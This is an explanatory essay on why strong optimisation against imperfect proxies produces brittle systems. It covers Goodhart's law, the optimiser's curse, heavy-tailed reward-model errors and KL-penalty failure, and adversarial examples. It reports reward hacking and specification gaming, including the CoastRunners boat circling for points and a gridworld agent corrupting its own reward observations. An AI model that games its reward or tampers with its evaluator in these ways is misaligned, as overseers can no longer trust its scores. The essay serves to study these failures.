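# How optimisation makes goal-pursuing systems brittle to adversarial inputs and distribution shift

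## What optimisation, brittleness and distribution shift mean

Optimisation is the search for an option that scores as high as possible on some measure. Engineers use it to shape aircraft wings, and airlines use it to set fares. Modern artificial intelligence depends on it almost entirely, since a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts a program to raise its score. A measure rarely captures everything its designers care about, and a thorough search tends to find the options that the measure scores wrongly. Such a search can produce what researchers call a brittle system, one that performs very well in the conditions of its training but loses most of its value after a small change in its inputs, data or surroundings.

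### Optimisation as selection

The simplest kind of optimisation is picking the best of n candidates. For example, a program writes n answers, scores each one by a rule, and returns the one with the highest score. *Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) treats this as "selection", in which a process can construct any option and get a score for it, and only the final choice counts. Filtering once has limited power, but repetition adds a great deal, as in natural selection, where each generation starts from the survivors of the one before.

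Planning fits the same description. A chess program, for example, considers a very large number of moves, scores each of them and plays the best. Reinforcement learning fits it too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Over many trials, the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely, so it selects among policies (rules for what to do in each situation) much as the best-of-n program selects among answers.

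Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects among possible results. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring it by how improbable an equally good result would be under random choice. If that probability is p, the process has exerted log₂(1/p) bits of optimisation. A one-in-a-million result comes to 19.9 bits (LessWrong reference entry *Optimization*). Picking the best of 16 candidates comes to roughly 4 bits, and each doubling of the number of candidates adds about one more. When training shifts the probabilities of outputs instead of picking from a list of candidates, researchers often use KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

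Demski points out a limit of the selection picture. A heat-seeking missile flies only one path, so any figure for how many alternatives it beat depends on a judgement about what else might have happened. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) avoids counting options by defining an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances. This definition makes resistance to disturbance part of optimising, but an optimiser can still be brittle, because the target it reliably returns to may not be the one its user wants. For example, a thermostat whose sensor reads three degrees too high will bring the room back to a temperature three degrees too low every time someone opens a window.

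### The true objective, the proxy and the boat race

The true objective, U, is what the designers want, and the proxy, V, is the score that the system optimises instead. The proxy error of an option is V − U. The evaluator computes V and may be a line of code, a suite of software tests, a neural network trained on human ratings, or another AI acting as judge.

The standard example is a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company had assumed that the score would reflect the aim, so it included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it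 could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

When people are trying to win the race, their score is a decent guide to how well they are racing. The proxy error was large only for a kind of behaviour that nobody at OpenAI had in mind. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of miniature test environments, reduces the problem to a few tiles. The boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. It can collect these points by stepping back and forth on a single tile, because the reward does not distinguish this from proper racing.

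Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. When the objective is a training reward, the usual name is reward hacking. They explain that the problem need not fade as algorithms get better. A poor algorithm may miss a loophole and produce something close to the intended behaviour, while a very good one finds it, so the same slight fault in the objective has worse results. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, conclude that large models that learn from internet text can make these failures worse.

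### Where a small error gets in

In the boat race, the error was in the evaluator, which rewarded the wrong behaviour. The agent neither misread the game nor had trouble playing it.

A system's inputs can also cause errors. An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs that make a model err, though it would mislead few people. A typical example is a photograph whose pixels an attacker has changed too slightly for anyone to notice, but enough to make an image classifier name the wrong animal. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use, and it can occur without an attacker. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention that the relationship between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A model that has learned this relationship perfectly from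 measurements near the ground will make errors higher up.

The remaining possibility is that the system learned the wrong goal, since several different goals may fit the behaviour that scored well in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new setting competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

These locations overlap in practice because evaluators have inputs too. In one of the gridworlds, the agent's task is to water tomatoes, but its reward is computed from what it observes. One tile alters those observations so that the reward is always at its maximum. An agent that stands on this tile both corrupts an input and games the evaluator. OpenAI raised a similar worry about reward functions that are themselves neural networks, which could have their own adversarial examples in the form of regions of high reward that match no sensible goal.

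### Garrabrant's argument that optimisation amplifies

Why should a small error matter at all? Most engineering tolerates small errors. Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, answers with two toy calculations.

A number drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003 per cent of the time (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006 per cent also counts draws below −4). The largest of a million such draws almost always exceeds 4. An outcome rare enough to ignore in a single draw becomes typical when the largest of many draws is selected, even though the distribution hasn't changed.

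The other calculation shows how a small change in the objective can reverse the result of a strong search while barely affecting a weak one. Suppose a search draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner is near 0 about 49 per cent of the time and near 1 about 51 per cent. Larger samples favour 1 because they are more likely to contain a number above 0.998, which is further from 0.499 than any number near 0 can be. The winner is near 1 about 93 per cent of the time with a thousand draws, and practically always with ten thousand. If the objective changes by 0.002, so that the search keeps the number furthest from 0.501, the odds with ten draws barely change, but the winner of ten thousand draws is practically always near 0.

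Garrabrant uses this to defend mathematical precision in AI safety. Experiments are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01 per cent from one of 99.99 per cent, which is enough in most fields. They are much worse at distinguishing 99.99 per cent from 100 per cent, and under strong optimisation that difference can decide what happens. Garrabrant accepts that rough reasoning is fine where no search acts on the answer. For instance, nobody has proved that no number above 1 consists only of 0s and 1s in every base from 2 to 6, but a simple probability estimate makes such a number so unlikely that one could safely bet against it. Garrabrant wants an understanding of AI systems closer to the one engineers have of steam engines, but doesn't demand certainty that a system will be safe, considering that an impossibly high standard.

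People who work in computer security call this way of thinking the security mindset. An ordinary programmer can neglect a bug that appears only under an absurd combination of inputs, since users will hardly ever supply it, but a security engineer has to take the bug seriously because attackers go looking for that combination. Garrabrant makes the wider claim that any optimisation distorts small probabilities, including a designer's own optimisation, which isn't hostile.

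Some researchers think the analogy with security goes too far. They point out that a training algorithm does not reason about how to outwit its designers, and they think it more sensible to study which errors it actually exploits. Others note that people optimise against one another all the time and mostly keep each other in check without any deep theory. Both objections leave the arithmetic intact, but they affect how much we can conclude from it. The toy examples show that a strong search finds extreme options, but not whether those options are bad.

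### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the law as the effect by which optimisation magnifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier post by Garrabrant, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law.

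*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind and affects every inexact measure. Suppose V = U + noise, where V is an option's score and U is its true value. An option with a very high V probably has both a high U and some lucky noise, so its true value tends to fall short of its score. A basketball coach who drafts players on height alone will get better players than one who drafts at random, but not the best ones.

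*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection pushes towards options unlike those on which anyone checked the proxy. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two kinds of case. In the first, the designers fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a relationship that curves noticeably only outside their data, and selection moves to where the curvature dominates. In the second, the model was right for the region they observed, but the world works differently outside it, as when a model of wind in the lowest layer of the atmosphere is applied higher up. *Embedded Agency* calls this kind of failure especially scary, because behaviour may change sharply with little or no warning.

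*Causal* Goodhart arises when a system acts on the world, whereas the previous two can arise when it only chooses among existing options. A planner who sites windmills using a map of wind speeds may put so many in one area that they slow the wind and make the map wrong. A policy-induced shift occurs when a system's own optimised behaviour changes its data in this way. In a cruder case of causal Goodhart, a teacher alters pupils' marks, which improves the measure without teaching the pupils anything.

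*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, of a colonial government in India that paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional effect doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems partly right, because Goodhart was describing a regularity that breaks down. In the noisy-score model, the proxy overstates how good the winners are, but choosing by it still beats choosing at random.

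### A weak claim and a strong claim

That difference is worth making precise, because people who say that optimisation amplifies error may mean either of two things.

The weak claim is that a proxy can be accurate on average but inaccurate for the options that score highest on it. Suppose we keep only the options with V ≥ t. The proxy error can average zero over all options, yet its average among the options kept grows as t rises. The strong claim is that beyond some point further optimisation makes the true outcome worse, so that the average of U among the options kept falls while V continues to rise, which is called overoptimisation.

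An invented example shows both at once. A system chooses among 1,000 options using a proxy for their true value. For 999 of them the proxy is exactly right, and their values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last option scores 20 but is worth −50. The average proxy error is 0.07, and a random check of 50 options would miss the faulty one about 95% of the time. The system draws n options at random, with repeats allowed, and picks the one with the highest score.

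| Options drawn (n) | Average score of the pick (V) | Average true value of the pick (U) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 16.3 | −28 |

Ten draws are much better than one, but a thousand are disastrous, and you can't tell this from the score. Suppose instead that the true values were normally distributed and the proxy error was a little normally distributed noise on every option. The winners' scores would still overstate their true value, so the weak claim would hold, but that true value would keep rising with n, so the strong claim would fail.

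Mathematicians who study the question divide the cases slightly differently, and their terms can mislead. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign case, in which the measure becomes less and less informative about differences among the top options while the goal still rises to its maximum. The benign and useless cases both fit the weak claim above, since the score pulls ahead of the true value in each. Only the harmful case supports the strong claim. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's models, which case occurs depends largely on how common very large proxy errors are.

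## Why picking the highest score picks out errors

The weak claim, that top scores overstate true value, holds even if the evaluator's errors average zero on every option. Whether the strong claim holds depends on both how common very large errors are and whether they tend to fall on bad options.

### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each project's errors would average zero over many repetitions, the estimate for the recommended project will be too high on average.

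Let b be the project with the highest true value U, and let k be the project with the highest estimate V. Then V(k) is at least V(b), which on average equals U(b) because the estimates are unbiased. So k's average estimate is at least U(b), while its true value is at most U(b) because b is the best project. The average estimate is higher than the average true value whenever noise has some chance of changing which project has the highest estimate.

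In Smith and Winkler's simplest illustration, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73 per cent of the time and the average overstatement falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a fault in the simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. With three standard deviations between the projects, the overstatement is only 0.07, so the curse is worst when the options are hard to tell apart.

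Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian remedy called "disciplined skepticism", in which the analyst moves each estimate towards the value that seemed likely beforehand, and moves noisier estimates further. For example, if true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate V whose error has variance s² is corrected to V/(1 + s²). A project that scores 3 with an error variance of 4 drops to 0.6, while one that scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25 drops only to 1.6 and becomes the better choice. When every error has the same variance, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged, so the analyst picks the same project but no longer expects too much from it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, is by a co-writer of an article with an overlapping analysis that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's. Both articles use hierarchical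 Bayesian models, which use the whole set of options to estimate how much true values typically vary.

How well the remedy works depends on how accurately the analyst models the errors, and a wrong model of the rare, very large errors can do a lot of harm.

### The same search with two kinds of error

Suppose that U and the proxy error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so an option that scores v has an average true value of v/2. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 and has a true value of about 1.77. With 10,000 candidates, these figures rise to about 5.45 and 2.72. The larger search widens the gap between score and true value, but it still finds a better option. A perfect evaluator would have found options with true values of 2.51 and 3.85, so this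 noisy one achieves 71 per cent of the possible gain in both searches.

The next case changes only the shape of the error distribution, which is now heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every positive c. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled here to have standard deviation 1. It produces a value above 10 about once in 4,800 draws, whereas a normal distribution with the same standard deviation practically never does.

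| Candidates | Score of the pick, normal error | True value, normal error | Score of the pick, heavy-tailed error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.26 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the true value of the top-scoring candidate peaks at about 1.3 with roughly 50 candidates, then falls back towards zero, the expected value of a random pick. A designer who tries 10,000 candidates gets less true value than one who tries ten, even though the score is eight times as high.

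A high score usually comes from the most probable combination of true value and error that can produce it. The probability density of a standard normal variable is proportional to e^(−x²/2). If both parts are normal, the density for a total of 10 is therefore proportional to e^(−25) when the true value and the error are each 5, but to e^(−50) when the true value is 0 and the error is 10, so high scores usually come from options that are both good and lucky. If the errors follow the heavy-tailed distribution instead, an error above 10 has a probability of one in 4,800, while a true value above 5 has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. Nearly every very high score then comes from one enormous error, and the option behind it is no better than average.

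The proxy's correlation with the true objective is 0.71 in both cases, so the designer could not tell which case applied by measuring it on randomly chosen options.

### When harder selection is useless and when it does harm

El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a designer who keeps only the top fraction α of options by score. They prove how the shape of the error's distribution affects whether score and true value are still correlated among the options kept. Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the true value. They write ε for the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value.

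With normal distributions, the correlation between the proxy and true value among the selected options tends to zero as the fraction selected, α, shrinks, but extremely slowly. The proxy remains informative roughly while α is larger than e^(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the size of the errors relative to the differences in true value. If ε is 0.1, a search can select one option in about 5 × 10²¹ before the proxy stops being informative.

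If the true value has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, harder selection eventually stops helping but never does harm. The exponential distribution is memoryless, which means that if an error exceeds some level, the expected excess is the same whatever the level. Among options that pass a high enough threshold, the good ones needed smaller errors to pass than the bad ones, but both exceed the threshold by the same amount on average. Their scores therefore don't help distinguish the good options from the bad ones, and raising the threshold further doesn't change the average true value.

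Power-law errors, whose density falls in proportion to x^(−β), do cause harm. The expected amount by which an option's score exceeds a high threshold t grows in proportion to the error the option needed to reach it. Options with true value u that pass the threshold have an average score of t + (t − u)/(β − 2), so the worst options that pass score highest on average. As the threshold increases, the average true value of the options that pass first rises, then drops sharply back to what it would have been with no selection.

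El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from this case that, as a rough rule, keeping a fraction smaller than about ε can be counterproductive. If the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.9, the designer should keep at least about the top half. Even at 0.99, the designer should keep at least the top 14 per cent. Safely keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995, which few real proxies approach.

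The rule does not apply to every heavy-tailed problem. If true values also follow a power law, with a heavier tail than the errors, the correlation between score and true value among the selected options tends to 1. The best options are then so much better than the rest that the errors hardly matter. If the errors have the heavier tail, selection does cause harm, but possibly only when it is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm appears only when the designer selects about one option in four million.

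### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of choosing from a fixed list of candidates. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to earn high predicted reward. To limit the effect of errors in the reward model, developers subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one. They hope that the reward model is accurate for answers like the original model's, so that staying close to that model keeps the predicted reward reliable.

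Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this hope can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the original model stays arbitrarily small. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the original model, but gives a very rare, enormously overrated kind of answer slightly more often.

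Suppose, for example, that the original model's answers earn a reward above t with probability t^(−3). Training raises the frequency of answers with rewards above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This adds about 10 or more to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats (units based on natural logarithms). If training instead raises the frequency of answers with rewards above one million to one in 100,000, the gain is at least as large but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. In both cases at least 99 per cent of the answers are unchanged, so their quality has barely changed. If the distribution had been light-tailed, with probability e^(−t) of a reward above t, each of these changes would have produced a divergence of about 10 nats.

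Kwa and colleagues find the opposite when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, gradually relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper limit. They also proved similar results for a system that selects options scoring above a threshold, to check that their findings do not depend on a peculiarity of KL divergence.

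Their failure result shows that harmful policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. With the usual penalty, Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, so true value could grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. In that case, once the reward is large, making the rare overrated answers more extreme raises it more than improving the ordinary ones does. A bounded reward would prevent the failure, but it can distort the task. For instance, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

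### When errors fall on bad options

In all the cases so far, selection could at worst return the average true value to its starting level. An independent error makes it harder to tell how good an option is, but it is no more likely to inflate the scores of bad options than those of good ones. Real errors may well inflate the scores of bad options more. For example, raters can score a confident but false answer highly because the falsehood is something they want to hear.

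El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which a proxy's errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but have heavier tails for worse options. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit. Someone who checked the proxy for bias and typical accuracy, even separately among good and bad options, would miss the problem.

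El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a milder and more realistic case, in which an algorithm recommends content and the user's stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The designer's measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure correlated at about 0.8 with the true goal. The candidate that scored highest on the measure had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They don't treat this as strong evidence about real platforms, but it shows how a measure that tracks the true goal fairly well can still be a very bad target when the system changes its users.

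Majka and El-Mhamdi studied the dependence between true value and error more systematically. They first assumed that the two follow a joint normal distribution, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the proxy score exceeds a high threshold t, the average true value is about t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This average keeps rising with t as long as a + c is positive, which is also the condition for the proxy to correlate positively with the true value. Under joint normality, any proxy with a positive correlation therefore stays helpful however strong the selection.

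Heavy-tailed errors change this result. In their other case, true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors tend to go with small true values. As selection gets stronger, the average true value falls to zero, the lowest possible, instead of returning to 1. It falls faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail. For example, among options whose error is more than ten times the smallest possible error, the average true value is 0.01 if the error density falls as x^(−3) and 0.001 if it falls as x^(−4). Errors this large are rarer with the lighter tail, so they are stronger evidence that an option is poor. Tail thickness alone is therefore not a measure of the danger.

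Selection can fail even without heavy tails if the error depends on the true value. Kwa and colleagues point to proxies that are unbiased at every level of true value but noisy only for mediocre options. Suppose that true values are normal with standard deviation 1, options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with standard deviation 2, and all others have no error. Selecting only the highest scores then yields mostly mediocre options with large positive errors. The average true value of the selected options never gets far above 1, even though much better options exist and the proxy scores them correctly.

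### The tails of real reward models

There is little direct evidence about which of these cases real training resembles. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used the models to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards for the generated texts looked approximately normally distributed, as did the small model's rewards for random strings. The distribution of Starling's rewards for random strings was ambiguous.

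Random sampling reveals little about extremes, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-reward strings with a method developed for attacking language models. The best string they found earned a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e^(−1340). If Llama gave this string 1 per cent of the time, the divergence would be 13.35 nats and the average reward would rise by only 0.02. One would expect this from a light tail, where extreme rewards are so rare that using them to raise the average much requires a large divergence.

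However, the search covered a negligible part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and a stronger method might have found more. Both reward models are also small by 2026 standards. More importantly, the experiment measured the tail of the score V, while the theorems concern the tail of the error V − U. Even if scores cannot exceed 10, the error is enormous when a catastrophic option scores 10, because its true value U is so low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that this may happen in practice, in which case the danger depends less on the proxy than on how bad the worst outcomes are. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual for a light-tailed score to have heavy-tailed errors. Resolving this would require reliable true values for the worst outputs, which the reward model cannot provide.

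Other researchers had already measured overoptimisation in reinforcement learning with small reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that answers with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They accept that better searches might still find heavy tails, or that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the two they examined.

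### How small a fault is enough

The proxy error, which the theorems on tails treat as noise, is often a systematic omission. In the boat race, for example, the score left out progress round the course. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, such as the revenue, quality and diversity of a content feed. Limited resources force trade-offs among these attributes, and the proxy includes only some of them.

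Their basic result is that if optimisation converges, it leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, and raise its score.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of their values, and the squares of those values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the feed starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and a system steadily increases the first two at the expense of the others. The proxy rises throughout, but true utility rises only until it reaches its maximum of 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

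Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further, but it assumes compactness, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or undesirable. If some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the incomplete proxy then eventually takes true utility below any given level.

Sven Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far attributes can fall. In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, neither attribute can go below zero, and 2^x + 2^y may not exceed 20. A system that maximises x alone ends near x = 4.25 and y = 0, with a utility of 4.25. It has done harm if it started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but some good if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, even though the compactness condition holds. The condition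 is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can surely fail for those functions too.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the current one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic result then implies that full optimisation of the proxy leaves people worse off than they started. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it isolates the right question, which is whether the designer has left out anything so important that losing it would outweigh every possible gain. Neth's result still concerns only the long run. How soon the harm arrives depends on the path the optimisation takes, and the model assumes almost nothing about that path. The result also relies on every attribute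 competing for the same resources, since an omitted attribute may survive intact if the system gains nothing by reducing it.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) finds that even a complete list of attributes would not remove the problem. In its model, developers can guarantee that an AI's values agree with human values on all but a fraction β of possible states of the world. A proxy is called catastrophic if optimising it hard enough brings human value down to its minimum, whatever the method of optimisation. In a finite world where no state is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy this guarantee if and only if β is at least one divided by the number of states, which is just large enough to allow a single misjudged state.

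Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which has four possible states. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that gives the first three the same values but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one state, yet a system that optimises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are over a million states, and 100,000 tests on randomly chosen ones would miss a single wrong value about 91 per cent of the time. If people consider some states perfect, the proxy can contain more errors safely, because it would also have to be wrong about all of the perfect states to lead the system to a bad one.

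Cross and colleagues prove that in a continuous world no such test excludes catastrophe, however small the tolerated error, because one can always add a thin spike to the proxy at the worst possible state. They also consider a proxy that rises with everything people value but weights those things differently than people do. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The proxy guarantees an efficient outcome, meaning that nothing people value could improve without something else they value getting worse. The result can therefore be no worse than the worst efficient outcome.

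### How much a designer would have to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a safe proxy must contain. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system brought them about. In their model, a system with no knowledge is fairly safe. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over. But a highly capable robot that maximised an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

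By their theorem, the proxy must carry at least D/p bits of information about the true objective. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety standard becomes more demanding relative to what maximising an arbitrary reward would achieve. The designer has to convey many acceptable outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

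How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale, the value associated with an arbitrary reward is 0.001, and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which developers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that for a coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach a terabyte, the probability that an arbitrary reward leads to a safe outcome would need to have trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

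The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning the value of one gives no information about the others. Real reward models work only because the values of different outcomes are related. For example, someone who dislikes one kind of power cut will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the number of groups needed could still be huge, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

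In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The system maximises λ times the proxy reward minus its KL divergence from the best policies available without any knowledge, so λ sets the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some positive λ for which the system does better than those uninformed policies, provided only that some of those policies really are better than others. A moderately constrained system can therefore create value from a proxy that would be disastrous for an unconstrained one. This does not contradict the failure of KL penalties under heavy tails, because the result assumes a finite set of outcomes, so rewards have a maximum. The proof does not provide a way to find the right λ.

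### From a possible disaster to a likely one

Most of these results show that a disastrous proxy can exist within some margin of error. Cross and colleagues put a spike on the worst possible state to construct a counterexample, and nothing in ordinary training is designed to produce such a spike. They acknowledge this, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

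*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that harm is plausibly the default result of strong optimisation. Training never quite achieves its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and optimisation stops early, and developers cannot write down exactly what they want. According to the paper, strong optimisation is safe only under narrow conditions, and nobody can show that the resulting errors meet them. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose systems. The paper shows that the errors exist, but being unable to tell harmless errors from harmful ones does not make the harmful ones likely. Some of the safe conditions are also not especially narrow. For example, if the errors and the true objective are jointly normal, strong optimisation is safe with any proxy that is positively correlated with the objective.

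A better argument for concern starts from the number of options. A railway with 40 switches has about a trillion configurations. An evaluator that is wrong about one in a million of them makes over a million errors, and a strong search will pick whichever of these the evaluator scores highest. Very likely, at least one of them is overrated. The danger depends on whether a typical overrated option is a minor nuisance or a disaster, which differs between tasks. A badly chosen route usually means a late train. Marklund and colleagues suppose that in complex environments almost any outcome that a very capable system steers towards for the wrong reasons will be terrible.

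Most known cases of reward hacking have been benign, as they acknowledge, which supports the milder view. But this evidence comes mainly from systems of limited capability, which their theory predicts can be safe even with a flawed proxy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has also succeeded so far, but Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why. Some other property of the errors or the training must be helping, and nobody has shown that it would still help under much stronger optimisation.

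To estimate how likely this failure is, we would need to know how often training produces each kind of proxy. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which should make an isolated spike in the proxy's score at the worst state unlikely. However, Cross and colleagues point out that simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and that a suitable choice of language can make any given proxy seem as likely or unlikely as we like. In the meantime, they see a role for quantilisers, which choose at random from the top-scoring options instead of always taking the maximum.

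## How a search finds inputs that fool its own evaluator

Image classifiers offer some evidence that ordinary training leaves serious errors in what a network learns. A trained classifier makes confident mistakes on images almost identical to ones it gets right, and a search using little compute finds these images. The same kind of search works against reward models, and a system that maximises a reward model's score runs this kind of search even without an attacker.

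### How tiny changes add up

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, but this doesn't protect them from adversarial inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even the simplest classifiers are vulnerable. A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker can change each number by at most ε, they can raise the total most by adding ε to every number with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every number with a negative one. This raises the total by εmn, where n is how many numbers the input contains and m is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows in proportion to n, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

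Suppose that a classifier reads a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values, and multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 before adding them up. Changing every value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, raises the total by 10.5 if each change is in the direction that increases it. In a standard logistic classifier, that can raise the probability of "cat" from 0.7 per cent to 99.6 per cent. If the attacker picks the directions at random, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by only 0.03. Choosing the directions makes changes of the same size almost 400 times as effective, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of values in the image.

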